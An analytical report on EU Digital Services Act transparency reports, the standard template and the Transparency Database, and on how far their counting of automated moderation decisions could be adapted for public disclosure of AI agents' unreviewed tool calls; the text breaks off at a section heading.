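# Digital Services Act Transparency Reports as a Template for Disclosing AI Agent Activity

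## What the EU reports are and why they are considered for AI agents

The Digital Services Act (DSA), Regulation (EU) 2022/2065, sets the duties of online intermediaries in the European Union, which are companies that carry, store or display what other people put online. It requires them to publish regular transparency reports on their content moderation. These reports show how many posts a company removed, how many accounts it suspended, how many of its decisions it reversed after a complaint, and how far it relied on automated tools. The reports are of interest for AI agents because agents, like these tools, take large numbers of actions that a person may never check.

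The DSA defines content moderation more broadly than the everyday sense of deleting posts. In the final text, as the Council of the European Union published it, Article 3(t) covers all activities, "whether automated or not", that aim to detect, identify and address illegal content or content that breaks the provider's own terms. Measures include removing a post, disabling access to it, demoting it (making it less visible), demonetising it (cutting off the money it earns), and suspending or closing the account behind it. Users might never notice some of these measures without being told.

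### How the duties rise with size

The DSA stacks its reporting duties. Each kind of provider owes what the row above it owes, plus something more.

| Provider | Article | How often | What the report must contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All intermediaries, including internet access providers | 15 | Yearly | Orders from national authorities; moderation on the provider's own initiative; complaints and reversals; use of automated tools, with indicators of their accuracy and possible error rate |
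| Hosting services | 15 | Yearly | Also notices of illegal content, the action that followed, and the number of notices processed by automated means |
| Online platforms | 24 | Yearly | Also disputes before out-of-court bodies and their outcomes; suspensions of users for misuse |
| Very large platforms | 42 | Every six months | Also moderation staff and accuracy indicators for each official EU language; monthly users in each member state |

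Under the DSA, an online platform is a hosting service that also spreads its users' content to the public. Micro and small enterprises are exempt from the reports unless they run a very large platform. The European Commission designates services as very large, and the threshold is 45 million average monthly users in the EU. According to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026), there were 28 such services after the designations of 31 August 2026, and the three new ones named in the title have until January 2027 to comply.

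ChatGPT was designated under the DSA as a search engine. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that OpenAI was already publishing DSA reports under the lighter rules for ordinary search engines. The heavier duties now apply to ChatGPT's search function, though some in the table's bottom row do not, because the wording of Article 42(2) on staff and accuracy by language mentions platforms but not search engines.

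Size in the DSA means the number of users and the size of the firm, neither of which measures how many decisions software makes. Size and the number of decisions probably rise together in content moderation, since more users post more content. They may not do so for agents, because a firm with few staff and customers can run a great many agents.

In addition to reporting totals, online platforms must send the Commission a statement of reasons for each decision that restricts a user, and the Commission publishes these statements in its Transparency Database. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected more than 630 million statements that eight social media platforms submitted for the second half of 2025.

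### From voluntary reports to a legal duty

Transparency reporting began with government demands and later extended to content moderation. *Greater transparency around government*, a Google blog post from April 2010, announced a "Government Requests tool" that showed, by country, how many demands Google had received for user data or content removal. The first figures covered July to December 2009, and Google planned to update them every six months, the interval that the DSA now sets for very large platforms. Google also disclosed how many removal requests it had not complied with, but could not yet do so for user data requests.

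Other companies followed, slowly at first. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) cites counts by the digital rights group Access Now: six companies published reports in 2012 and more than 60 in 2015. The turning point was 2013, when Edward Snowden disclosed the extent of US surveillance and internet companies came under pressure to show what they handed over to governments. In 2015, the online marketplace Etsy published the first report on how a company enforced its own rules. Civil society groups pushed for more detail throughout. Their efforts included the Santa Clara Principles of 2018, which set out what companies should disclose about moderation (Ross, 2026, *Exploring best practices for transparency reporting and user notice*).

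In 2019, Access Now warned that growth in the number of companies publishing voluntary reports had slowed since 2013, and Bommasani and colleagues describe a steep fall in new voluntary reporting by major platforms after 2021. Companies can also withdraw voluntary reports they have already published. When X, formerly Twitter, released a report in September 2024, it took down every report issued since 2011 under its previous ownership, according to Access Now's *Transparency Reporting Index 2025* (2025).

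The DSA took that choice away. The first very large platforms published reports in October 2023, and the yearly duty on other intermediaries began on 17 February 2024, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. Many companies' first reports were due a year later, and Mätzler and Jokic, in *The EU Digital Services Act*, call 2025 the first year in which everyone in scope had to publish. The early reports already included information that platforms had not been eager to publicize. For example, Bommasani and colleagues note that X had over 2,000 moderators whose primary language was English, but at most two each for Bulgarian, Croatian, Dutch, Hebrew, Italian, Latvian and Polish.

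The early reports had no common format. Services used different file formats, labels and categories, and the largest platforms' reports did not cover the same months. A standard template, set by Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835, has applied since 1 July 2025. The first reports to use it came out in February 2026, and a second round followed in August. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) presents comparisons between platforms as now easy, for example of how many decisions each took on scams or the protection of minors. That claim was about the format and was made within days of the reporting deadline. When Trujillo and colleagues tested data from the eight largest social media platforms, they found problems at all eight.

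Ross, writing for the Global Network Initiative, an alliance that assesses technology companies on free expression and privacy, heard from companies that mandatory reporting sometimes weakens internal support for voluntary reporting. Smaller firms in particular struggle to fit different countries' rules into one reporting system. At other companies, the mandates seem to have strengthened the culture of disclosure. Anyone designing a reporting duty for AI agents would have to consider both effects, because most of what the public knows about agent activity comes from companies that chose to publish it.

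### What an agent does and who can see it

An AI agent is an AI system equipped with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. This definition follows *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The study acknowledges that the field has not agreed on a definition. A chatbot without tools produces text for a person to read, while an agent asked to move a meeting might look up a calendar, write to the other participants and change the entry.

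Each use of a tool is a tool call, so moving the meeting takes three calls. Anthropic treats tool calls as the building blocks of agent behaviour. They are the smallest actions that a model provider can usually count.

Human review means that a person examines an action or its result and can stop or reverse it. Someone who clicks "approve" may be doing this, or may be clicking by reflex without examining anything.

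The question for disclosure is then this: how many of an agent's actions does no person review, and who outside the company can know?

Even a model's provider may not know how many agent actions go unreviewed. When other firms build agents on Anthropic's models, Anthropic sees individual tool calls but cannot reliably group them into sessions, and it cannot see whether the customer later checks the result. With Claude Code, its own programming agent, it can follow the work from start to finish. A provider's count of unreviewed actions would therefore be fairly reliable for its own products but partly guesswork for agents other firms build on its models.

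Outsiders know even less. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) cites the 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 agent products, which found that fewer than 20% of developers disclose formal safety policies and fewer than 10% report external safety evaluations. These figures are only indirect evidence about the disclosure of agent activity, but developers who don't disclose their safety policies seem unlikely to disclose how often their agents act unsupervised. Ross notes that OpenAI and Anthropic do publish transparency reports of the 2010 kind, on what governments demand of them. Those reports don't cover what the companies' agents do.

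The DSA's transparency reports are considered as a template for AI agents because content moderation posed a similar problem. Platforms were making hundreds of millions of decisions, software made many of them, and the companies held all the records. The DSA requires the companies to count what it specifies and to disclose how accurate their automated tools are.

Platform moderation and agent activity also differ in ways that affect every later comparison. A platform moderates its own service under its own rules, so it knows what it did. An agent often acts on somebody else's systems at a customer's request, and the model provider, the customer and the owner of the affected system may each hold part of the record. Every decision in the Transparency Database restricts a user in some way, but a tool call may only open a file. A raw total of tool calls would count opening a file the same as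 making a payment.

### The earlier attempt to carry platform reporting over to AI

In February 2024, Bommasani and colleagues, a group mainly from Stanford and Princeton, were the first to propose that developers of foundation models should publish structured reports at regular intervals. Foundation models are the large general-purpose models on which chatbots and agents run. The group based six principles for designing the reports on what social media companies had got right and wrong in more than a decade of reporting.

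Platforms already met three of the criteria, at least in part. Their reports were centralised, so readers knew where to look. They were structured, usually with separate sections for government requests for user data, legal takedown requests, intellectual property, and enforcement of the platform's own policies. The better ones also gave context, which readers need because they cannot be expected to know what a given platform means by a "user".

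On the other three, platforms generally fell short:

- **Independent specification.** Companies decided for themselves what to include, and could report only on matters that suited them.
- **Standardisation.** Form and indicators varied so much that nobody could readily compare two platforms or add up their figures.
- **Stated methods.** Reports often did not explain how the company had calculated a number, though even a count of users depends on how one removes duplicates.

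When that verdict was given, the EU's detailed templates were still in draft, as Bernard (2024) noted in *Constructing Transparency Reporting for AI Foundation Models*. The standard template has since addressed the first two failings, at least on paper. Methods are still a problem. Trujillo and colleagues found that Google, in its first standardised report, complained that the Commission had given no precise guidance on how to count users.

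Bommasani and colleagues fixed the contents of their own scheme's reports in advance, using 100 indicators from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an earlier exercise in which ten major developers scored an average of 37 out of 100. The indicators cover what goes into a model (data, labour, computing power), the model itself (capabilities, risks, evaluations) and its use after release. A developer that will not disclose an item should keep the field in the report and, where it can, justify the omission, so that readers can see what is missing. They also suggested that governments could collect the reports in one database, following the EU's precedent.

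They also compared the indicators with six laws, bills and voluntary codes. The overlap ranged from five indicators for the 2023 US executive order on AI to 30 for the EU's AI Act. The proposal therefore went far beyond what any government had yet required.

Under the scheme, developers would report how often users break their usage policies. Bommasani and colleagues warn that companies don't detect every violation, and they propose borrowing a method from social media companies, which estimate the true rate by having people judge a uniformly random sample of posts. A provider could do the same with agents' tool calls where privacy rules let its staff view them.

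But the scheme is much more about models than about what agents do. It would cover how a developer built, tested and released a model, and something about who uses it, but not how many actions agents took in the past six months or what share of them a person reviewed. This gap matters because the model alone does not determine how an agent behaves. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* argues that behaviour depends on four layers working together: the model, the harness (the software that runs it), the tools, and the environment in which it operates. Bernard had thought that standard reports might be easier for foundation models than for platforms, since the models resemble one another more. Much of that advantage disappears with agents, because customers combine the same model with different tools and permissions.

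No proposal for DSA-style reports on agent activity had been found by December 2026, so the comparison here is analysis rather than a summary of an existing proposal. The closest idea concerns how platforms treat agents rather than what agents do. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) calls on platforms to disclose what access they allow visiting agents, what they block and on what grounds. Agents would have to identify themselves and show that someone had authorised them. Anthropic's study also cites work by Chan and colleagues (2024) on agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. Identifiers and logs would supply the records needed for public totals, but someone would still have to decide what to count and who must publish it.

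## The standard tables and the public record of each decision

The DSA's two forms of reporting cover the same moderation decisions. Transparency reports give totals, and the Transparency Database holds a record of each decision. A disclosure rule for AI agents could take either form, but the two forms would raise very different problems.

### What the standard template contains

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) sets the standard template for transparency reports. The template has a quantitative part with eight sections and a qualitative part with one.

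| Section | What the provider reports |
|---|---|
| 1. Identification | Its name, the reporting period and the publication dates |
| 2. Government orders | Orders to act against illegal content or to hand over information, by member state, with median response times |
| 3. Notices | Notices of illegal content, the items they point to, the actions that followed and the median time taken |
| 4. Own-initiative measures | Measures that no notice or order prompted, by reason and by type of restriction |
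| 5. Complaints and disputes | Complaints, out-of-court disputes, their outcomes, and suspensions for misuse |
| 6. Automated means | Measures and notices that software handled, and how accurate the software was |
| 7. Staff (very large platforms) | Moderators inside and outside the company, by language |
| 8. Users (very large platforms and search engines) | Average monthly users in each member state |

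Section 4 covers the measures that platforms take on their own initiative, which Trujillo and colleagues note are the vast majority. Its rows give the reason for a measure, such as animal welfare or fraud, and its columns give the type of restriction. The fourteen types range from a label on a post to the closure of an account. Providers fill in one sheet for measures based on the law and another for measures based on their own terms.

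The qualitative part has eleven text fields, each limited to 5,000 characters. Providers use them to describe their automated tools, the safeguards on those tools, and moderators' training and support. They must also state how much illegal or rule-breaking content users were exposed to, for example as a share of all views, and disclose any substantive change in how they calculate their figures. Bommasani and colleagues had faulted voluntary reports for leaving out methods. These fields address that complaint, although a provider could write very little in them.

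### Files, deadlines and corrections

Providers must publish the tables as CSV files, a plain-text format that any spreadsheet program can open. The European Commission also requires counts to be written as whole numbers, percentages as values between 0 and 1, and median times in hours. A researcher can then load many reports with the same few lines of code.

A provider enters 0 in a cell if something could have happened in the period but did not, such as receiving an order about animal welfare. It leaves the cell blank if the thing could not have happened, such as a payment restriction on a service that does not impose them.

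Very large platforms report on January to June and on July to December, whereas their half-years previously ran from the date each platform was designated. All other providers report on the calendar year. Every report is due within two months of the end of its period. For the other providers, 2026 is the first full year under the template, and their reports on it are due by the end of February 2027.

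Reports must stay public for at least five years. A provider may correct a report, but it has to mark the new version, highlight and date the changes, and explain its reasons and method. The old version stays online beside the new one. X took down its voluntary reports in 2024, but it could not lawfully take down these reports within the five years.

The regulation does not require anyone to check the files before publication. Trujillo and colleagues found that YouTube gave only the web address of a PDF report where it should have entered its user numbers. They propose that software test every report against the template before publication, as the Transparency Database already does with each record.

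### How the template fixes categories

The list of main categories is closed, so providers may not add their own. Fourteen describe kinds of content, from animal welfare to violence. Three more cover what is left over, such as notices whose sender did not say what was illegal.

Providers have more freedom with sub-categories. Each of the fourteen content categories ends in an "other" row, which a provider can repeat as often as it likes, as long as each copy has its own description. The regulation gives the example of doxing, the publication of someone's private details. A platform that wants to report doxing separately adds a row for it under cyber violence and notes that its figure for harassment now excludes doxing. The platform in the example took 15 measures against cyber violence: 3 for harassment, 4 for incitement, 1 for stalking and 7 for doxing. The sub-category figures must always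 add up to the figure for the main category.

They can do so only because the European Commission banned double counting. A post may be both a threat and hate speech, but the provider has to choose the category that fits best, and a specific category takes precedence over a general one. Incitement to violence against women therefore goes under cyber violence against women, not general hate speech. Each category's figure is a minimum, since some posts that fit it are counted under another category. Two platforms might also sort the same post differently. Providers can explain such choices in context columns beside the figures, but they may leave those columns empty.

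One event can also produce several counts. In another of the regulation's examples, a provider receives two notices, one about ten items and the other about a single item. The provider reports two notices and eleven items, so quoting only the items could make the same workload look more than five times larger than quoting only the notices. If two people send notices about the same video, the provider again reports two notices. It reports what it did about the notices in further columns.

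### What the Transparency Database records

Article 17 of the DSA requires every hosting service to give users a statement of reasons when it restricts their content. Under Article 24(5), only online platforms must also send the statement to the Commission. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a cloud storage service has to inform its customer but does not report to the Commission's database.

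The law sets a minimum for what a statement contains, which Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Transparency*, compare with the database's actual fields. The platform must give:

- the restriction, where it applies and for how long
- the facts behind the decision, including whether a notice prompted it
- any use of automated tools to find the content or decide about it
- the law or the term of service that the content broke
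- the ways in which the user can contest the decision.

A platform first registers with its Digital Services Coordinator, the national authority that supervises compliance with the DSA. It tests its system on a trial version of the database, then submits statements through a web form or an API, a direct connection between its software and the database. According to the European Commission's *API and Schema*, one API call can carry up to 100 statements. The database rejects a statement that lacks a required field or contains a value outside the permitted list, and one faulty statement blocks the whole batch.

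A reader of the sample record in that documentation can learn that a platform blocked access to a video, ended payments and suspended a business account, with effect in Portugal, Spain and Germany. The category was cyber violence against women. The notice came from a trusted flagger, a body with expertise in illegal content whose notices have priority. Software played some part in the decision.

The reader cannot learn what the video showed or who posted it, because the database does not hold the moderated content and platforms must remove personal data. The public can therefore count decisions but cannot judge whether any of them was right without seeing the content, which Article 40 of the DSA may open to vetted researchers. The database also omits the user's options for appeal. The European Commission considers these relevant only to that user, but Kaushal and colleagues point out that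 Article 17 lists them among the required contents of a statement of reasons.

### The scale of the database

The database opened in September 2023. Kaushal and colleagues sampled ten days that November and found 131 million statements, more than half of them from Google Shopping. Shopping services can produce more moderation decisions than social media, although social media gets most of the attention in debates about moderation.

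The eight social media platforms that Trujillo and colleagues studied submitted 630.27 million statements in the second half of 2025, an average of about 3.4 million a day.

| Platform | Statements, July to December 2025 | Statements per monthly EU user |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 184.06 million | 0.70 |
| TikTok | 169.25 million | 0.95 |
| Pinterest | 169.07 million | 2.00 |
| Instagram | 53.17 million | 0.18 |
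| YouTube | 51.88 million | 0.11 |
| Snapchat | 2.45 million | 0.03 |
| X | 0.22 million | 0.003 |
| LinkedIn | 0.18 million | 0.003 |

A platform's number of users is a poor predictor of how many statements it submits. Pinterest has fewer than a fifth of YouTube's users in the EU but submitted over three times as many statements. X's figure is so low partly because X submits statements only about illegal content, not about decisions it takes under its own terms.

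Few readers can handle this much data. An analysis needs roughly 5 to 10 gigabytes of storage for each day of records, according to slides from FOSDEM, a conference for open-source developers. The Commission offers a dashboard of totals for readers who can't work with the full records.

Volume also limits how long individual records stay accessible. Under the European Commission's *Data Retention Policy* (2024), a statement is searchable for 180 days and after that appears only in downloadable daily files. According to the FAQ, those files move to internal storage after 18 months, while the dashboard keeps its totals for five years. The European Commission's *Explore Data Overview* gives five years for the downloads too, which conflicts with the FAQ. If the FAQ is right, the public loses access to the individual records long before it loses access to the transparency reports.

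### Decisions that fit the fields badly

Every statement must name the type of content concerned: app, audio, image, product, synthetic media, text, video or "other". There is no type for accounts, although a platform can report in a separate field that it suspended or closed one. Trujillo and colleagues found that more than 75% of the statements from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had the type "other", and that every one of these carried the description "accounts". Sorting Meta's decisions by type would therefore put their most common target in a category meant for exceptions.

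Pinterest put all its statements under "other", nearly always with the description "Pin", which can mean an image or a video. The Commission revised the fields in July 2025 but did not fix the handling of accounts, which researchers had already criticised. Trujillo and colleagues want the database to distinguish the target of a measure from what broke the rules, so that a platform could report closing an account because of a post.

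Platforms also have considerable choice about what to fill in. When Kaushal and colleagues examined the schema, or list of fields, it had 33 fields for the substance of a decision. Only eight were always mandatory. Another eleven depended on the answers to other fields, eight were optional, and the documentation was unclear for six.

The July 2025 revision aligned the database's categories with those in the standard template. This makes the two easier to compare, but it makes trends harder to follow because older statements keep their old labels. "Pornography or sexualized content", for example, is no longer a main category. A researcher who studies moderation before and after the revision has to match the old categories to the new ones.

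### The case against standard metrics

A better list of options would not satisfy every critic. Keller, who directs a programme on platform regulation at Stanford and was formerly a lawyer at Google, argues in *The Rise of the Compliant Speech Platform* (2024) that measuring work changes how people do it. Surgeons judged on successful outcomes may avoid hard cases, and moderators may respond similarly to metrics. Some trust and safety professionals told Keller that they expected regulators to focus on turnaround time because it is easy to quantify. A platform under time pressure may then favour rules that a moderator can enforce with one click.

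The template does require median times for orders, notices, complaints and disputes, because the DSA itself already required them. However, the instructions may strengthen the incentive by letting providers exclude notices on which they decided not to act. The time a moderator spends before rightly leaving a post online therefore need not appear anywhere.

Keller also expects standard categories to influence platforms' rules. A platform can explain a decision in its own words, but picking a category from the regulator's list is easier, and writing rules that match the list may be even easier. In *Statement of Daphne Keller*, testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Keller (2022) adds that a platform might adopt blunter rules, or enforce fewer of them, to reduce its reporting work. Users would then have less choice between communities with different standards.

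In 2024 Keller pointed out that the database listed "gender-based violence" as a reason but had no equivalent for violence based on sexual orientation. The current list has a main category for cyber violence against women and still has no counterpart for sexual orientation, though hate speech "based on protected characteristics" may cover part of it. Platforms can describe their own sub-categories, so the list makes some reasons easier to report than others but doesn't rule any out.

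The European Commission's *Commission harmonises transparency reporting rules under the Digital Services Act* (2024) gives the main reply, which is that outsiders found it hard to assess or compare platforms from the earlier free-form reports. Keller accepts much of this and writes that unless outsiders can see and understand moderation systems, platforms "can only ever check their own homework".

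Neither side has strong evidence yet. Keller draws on conversations with moderators and auditors and on parallels from other fields. Keller makes a good case that compliance work has moved staff and money, but gives no example of a platform that rewrote its rules to fit the tables. The Commission promised that the reports would be comparable, which is only partly true so far. Trujillo and colleagues found that the reports now share a structure, but platforms still interpret the same terms differently.

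The worry about uniformity seems weaker for AI agents. Communities can reasonably differ about what people may say, but few users would want agents to vary in how carefully they handle payments. The worry about incentives still applies in full. If a provider had to publish the share of actions that a person approved, the easiest way to raise it would be to show users more approval prompts, which they might click without reading. A provider could also reduce its number of unreviewed actions by bundling ten steps into one tool call.

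### What carries over to AI agents

The rules on files, periods, retention and revisions do not depend on what the figures count, so reports on agents could adopt them almost unchanged. The distinction between zero and blank would become more useful, because readers would learn what agents can do as well as what they did. A zero under "payments" would mean that an agent could have paid for something but did not, while a blank would mean that it had no way to pay.

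The reporting schedule may be too slow. With six-month periods and two months to publish, the public might not learn until the end of August what agents did in early January, and the provider could have replaced the model by then. Shorter periods would help but cost more. A provider could also break its figures down by product and model version, so that readers could at least tell which system they cover.

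An AI agent's tool calls closely parallel the example of two notices and eleven items. An agent that deletes ten files with one call and one file with another has made two calls and deleted eleven files. A report that counted only calls would leave out most of the effect.

The DSA template is least useful for choosing categories. The DSA's categories are based on existing laws and platforms' terms, which already distinguished fraud from hate speech, but there is no established list for agents' actions. The layout of the own-initiative tables could still work for agents. The rows might show the field of use, such as finance or software development, and the columns might show the kind of action: reading data, changing or deleting it, sending messages, spending money, running code or starting other agents.

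*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) suggests that real-time monitoring could flag economic transactions above a certain amount, heavy use of computing power, large numbers of sub-agents (agents that another agent has started), and simultaneous connections to many physical systems. These thresholds single out actions that could have large consequences.

General-purpose tools would be hard to fit into any closed list. An agent that can run code can do almost anything with that one tool, and a short program might delete files, send an email and buy something. If the provider reports this as "ran code", the three effects are hidden, much as Meta's accounts are hidden under "other". A ban on double counting would make this worse, because the provider could count only one of the effects.

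The template's section on staff already handles items that fit more than one category. A moderator who speaks German, French and English counts once under each language but only once in the total. A tool call could likewise count once under each effect it had and only once in the total. "Other" rows with required descriptions would let providers report new kinds of action before anyone revises the list.

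### Why a public record of every agent action is harder

Producing the records would not be the main obstacle. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers can design AI agents to document their own activities in detail, which arguably makes them easier to follow than human agents in some respects. It also warns that AI agents work too fast and at too large a scale for traditional monitoring.

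An activity log records certain inputs and outputs of an agent, such as the user's instruction, a tool call and the tool's reply. Chan and colleagues expect logs to be most useful after an incident, when investigators have to trace harm to its source. The deployer, the company that runs the agent for its users, can in principle log everything the agent does, while a tool provider can log only the requests that reach its own service. Chan and colleagues discuss giving investigators, regulators and researchers access to these logs, which is much more limited than publishing each entry.

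Volume is one reason for caution. If a provider's agents carried out a million tasks a day with 50 tool calls each, the provider would have to submit 50 million records a day, nearly fifteen times as many as the eight social media platforms together submitted in late 2025. Most would describe trivial steps. *The DSA's Industrial Model for Content Moderation* (Keller, 2022) likened plans such as the DSA to a map in a Jorge Luis Borges story that is as large as the territory it depicts. A public log of every tool call would come much closer to duplicating the activity it records than the Transparency Database does.

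These records would also be harder to justify. Each statement in the database repeats an explanation that the platform already owed to a user, but most tool calls restrict nobody, so there is no explanation to repeat.

Privacy is a harder problem for agents than for moderation. The database can leave out the content and the user's identity because a record such as "removed a video as a scam" is informative without them. The equivalent record for an agent might be "sent an email", which is too vague to be of much use. Adding details such as the recipient and the subject would make it useful but could expose the user. Chan and colleagues warn that if agents take over many of a person's activities, information about the agents may amount to information about the person. Logs may also count as personal data under EU law.

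Removing names may not be enough to keep people anonymous. Keller recalls in the Senate testimony that the researcher Latanya Sweeney found the Massachusetts governor's health records in supposedly anonymous data, and that others identified people from viewing histories Netflix had released.

Business customers have their own secrets, and some providers promise not to log their inputs or outputs. Chan and colleagues note that these promises have limits, since Google's version kept logs for 72 hours. A duty to publish every action would still be hard to reconcile with such promises.

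Detailed records could also help attackers. They might reveal which systems a company's agents can reach, or how large a transaction must be to trigger a provider's monitoring. According to Keller's testimony, one of the most important concerns in transparency law is the similar risk that disclosures help spammers and harassers avoid a platform's defences.

Totals would avoid most of these problems. Chan and colleagues describe a range of detail in logging, from high-level summaries or samples to a complete record, and suggest collecting more where the risk is higher. Access can also vary, so that some parties see only aggregated statistics, others see records without identities, and a few with a compelling reason see identifiable records. The US commodities regulator already does something similar by collecting identifying information about traders whose transactions exceed a threshold.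 If a total covers so few users that it might identify someone, a provider can add a little random noise to it, a technique called differential privacy. Keller cautions that this can hinder research on small groups.

A provider might not need logs to produce totals. Chan and colleagues stress that real-time monitoring can work without storing what an agent did. By the same logic, a provider could keep a running count of agents' payments and store nothing else. This would protect users very well, but nobody could check the figure afterwards.

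Test tasks are another way to protect privacy. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) notes that researchers have studied agents' behaviour on such tasks instead of reading real users' logs. Tests can show how an agent tends to behave, but not how often it acts without review in real use.

A provider could take random samples of real tool calls and would need to publish only the results. These samples give good estimates of common events but are likely to miss rare ones. If one call in a million does serious damage, a sample of 10,000 calls has only about a 1% chance of including one. The provider could therefore record every action above a certain level of significance, such as a large payment or the deletion of a database, and sample the rest.

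Chan and colleagues argue that such logs may have to be kept for a significant period after the agent is gone, because some harms appear late or become visible only across many cases. For example, a hiring agent's bias might not show until a company has used it for years. According to its FAQ, the Transparency Database removes individual records from public view after 18 months, which would be too soon in that case. But each additional year of storage increases the risk that private data will leak.

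## How the EU rules count decisions made without a human

Platforms report two kinds of figures on automation under the DSA. The standard template gives totals of the measures and notices that software handled alone, and each record in the Transparency Database shows what part software played in one decision. Of the statistics the law now requires, these are the closest to a count of actions that no person reviewed. Both depend on what "automated" means, but neither the template nor the database defines it, and platforms have filled in the fields in ways that are hard to reconcile.

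### The rows in the standard template

Section 6 of the template has one row for measures "solely taken by automated means" and another for measures "not taken by automated means". The European Commission's instructions explain the first as measures processed only by automated means and the second as measures not processed by automated means. Providers fill in both rows for all measures together and again for own-initiative measures. Hosting services add a similar pair for notices of illegal content, and online platforms add another for notices from trusted flaggers. Very large platforms also break down the measures by official EU language, so a reader could see whether a platform relies on software more heavily in Maltese than in German.

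No row covers measures in which software and people both took part, so readers have to calculate their number by subtraction. For own-initiative measures, they add the totals from the two sheets in section 4 (one for the law, one for the platform's terms) and subtract both rows in section 6. For notices, they subtract from the number received. This doesn't work for all measures combined, because the template gives the number of government orders but not the number of measures that followed them.

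The subtraction also assumes that the provider followed the instructions and not just the row names. Suppose software finds a post and a moderator decides to remove it. A person took that measure, so it fits the row name "not taken by automated means", but the instructions exclude it from that row because software processed the case. A provider that goes by the names will appear to have no middle group.

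The DSA itself is less strict about notices. Article 15(1)(b) requires the number processed "by using automated means", without the word "solely". Readers can calculate that number by subtracting the notices processed without software from the total.

The figures for notices include those that led to no action, so they cover decisions to leave a post online. The own-initiative figures count only measures taken, so they omit cases where software flags a post and a moderator finds nothing wrong with it. The public therefore cannot tell how often moderators overrule the software, which would be some of the best evidence of whether they examine the posts it flags.

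Trujillo and colleagues report that Snapchat used the template's context column to state that people review all trusted flagger notices without automated means. An explanation like this is more informative than the number beside it.

### One column with two meanings

The own-initiative tables in section 4 have their own column on automation, whose heading and instruction do not match. The heading, "Number of measures taken after detection with solely automated means", refers to how the platform found the content. The instruction tells providers to count measures taken "solely using automated means", which refers to how the platform handled the whole case.

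The regulation offers some support for each reading. Its introduction to the table requires providers to categorise measures by detection method, which fits the heading. But the instruction is the text that specifies what to enter in the cell.

Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts on its own initiative. Software finds and removes 600 of them with no human involvement. It finds another 250, and a moderator confirms each removal. People find and remove the remaining 150.

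| Field | Reading | Removals counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation column in section 4 | Heading: software alone found the post | 850 | 85% |
| Automation column in section 4 | Instruction: software alone handled the case | 600 | 60% |
| "Not taken by automated means" in section 6 | Name: a person took the decision | 400 | 40% |
| "Not taken by automated means" in section 6 | Instruction: software played no part | 150 | 15% |

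The platform could defend reporting an automated share of either 85% or 60%. Only the 60% figure measures how many posts were removed without a person's involvement. Reading the 85% figure this way would overstate the number by 250 posts, or more than 40%. A platform could also appear to cut its automation by 25 percentage points in six months by changing how it interprets the rules.

Readers can sometimes tell which interpretation a platform chose. In this example, the section 6 row for own-initiative measures solely taken by automated means should contain 600. If the section 4 columns add up to 850, the platform probably counted detection. If they also add up to 600, either the platform counted whole cases or its moderators confirmed nothing the software found.

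### The two fields in the database

The Transparency Database records automation in detection separately from automation in decisions. A platform must enter "yes" or "no" for automated detection, and must describe the decision as fully automated, partially automated or not automated. This is a better design than the template's because partially automated decisions have their own category.

In the example, the 600 removals would be "yes" for automated detection and "fully automated" for the decision, and the 150 would be "no" and "not automated". The 250 are harder to classify. Detection is "yes" because software found them, but the decision could be "partially automated" because software proposed it, or "not automated" because a moderator made it.

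The European Commission's documentation for the database does not explain the three values of the decision field, and one of its error examples still gives "Yes" and "No" as the only valid answers. It describes the detection field as indicating a "decision taken in respect of automatically detected means", which is barely intelligible. These are small slips, but platforms' engineers need this documentation to build their reporting systems.

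"Partially automated" can cover very different amounts of human work. Software might only set the order in which a moderator reads posts, or it might recommend a removal that the moderator confirms. A moderator might also judge one image, after which software removes thousands of copies that the moderator never sees. The platform could give all of these posts the same label as posts that a moderator examined one by one.

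### What platforms declared for late 2025

In the records for the second half of 2025, the share of automated decisions ranges from almost all to almost none. The table compares these records with the platforms' transparency reports, using findings from Trujillo and colleagues.

| Platform | Database records | Transparency report |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | About 91% fully automated | A fairly similar automated share |
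| Pinterest | 99% partially automated, after detection without software | Very high levels of solely automated measures |
| Facebook and Instagram | None fully automated | Extensive automation |
| X | Almost none automated | No comparison possible, as X submits no own-initiative records |

TikTok reported about 154 million fully automated decisions in six months, or more than 800,000 a day. Facebook and Instagram together submitted 237 million records and marked none as fully automated. Those records make up 38% of the eight platforms' total, so any combined figure for social media depends heavily on how Meta chose to label its decisions.

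The same contradiction appeared in the database's first 100 days. In *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023), Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci cross-checked reports and records from that period. X, Facebook and Instagram reported extensive use of solely automated moderation, but their records showed no corresponding fully automated decisions. The standard template has since changed the reports, but the contradiction remains at Meta.

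X's records are also suspicious because X marked nearly all its decisions as made without automation and on the same day the user posted the content. Trujillo and colleagues call this implausible. A team of moderators could handle the volume, since X submitted only about 1,200 records a day, but it is harder to believe that people working without software would almost always act on the day the content was posted.

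Pinterest's labels might make sense if moderators judge an image once and software then removes its copies. A platform that works this way may report that it detected the content without software and that the decision was partly automated. This would also explain why Pinterest's decisions came so late, at a median of 372 days after the content was created. But this is a guess, and Trujillo and colleagues found the pattern odd. If Pinterest had chosen "fully" instead of "partially", the fully automated share across all eight platforms combined would have risen by about 27 percentage points without any change in how Pinterest moderates.

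The European Commission's home page for the database also gives an overall figure of 43% fully automated decisions, out of 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over 180 days. Google Shopping and a few other marketplaces still dominate the database, according to *EU DSA — Statements of Reasons*, Kieran Maynard's monthly summary of the data. The 43% therefore reflects how shops handle listings far more than how social media handle speech, and it includes Meta's figure of zero.

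### How far reports and records disagree

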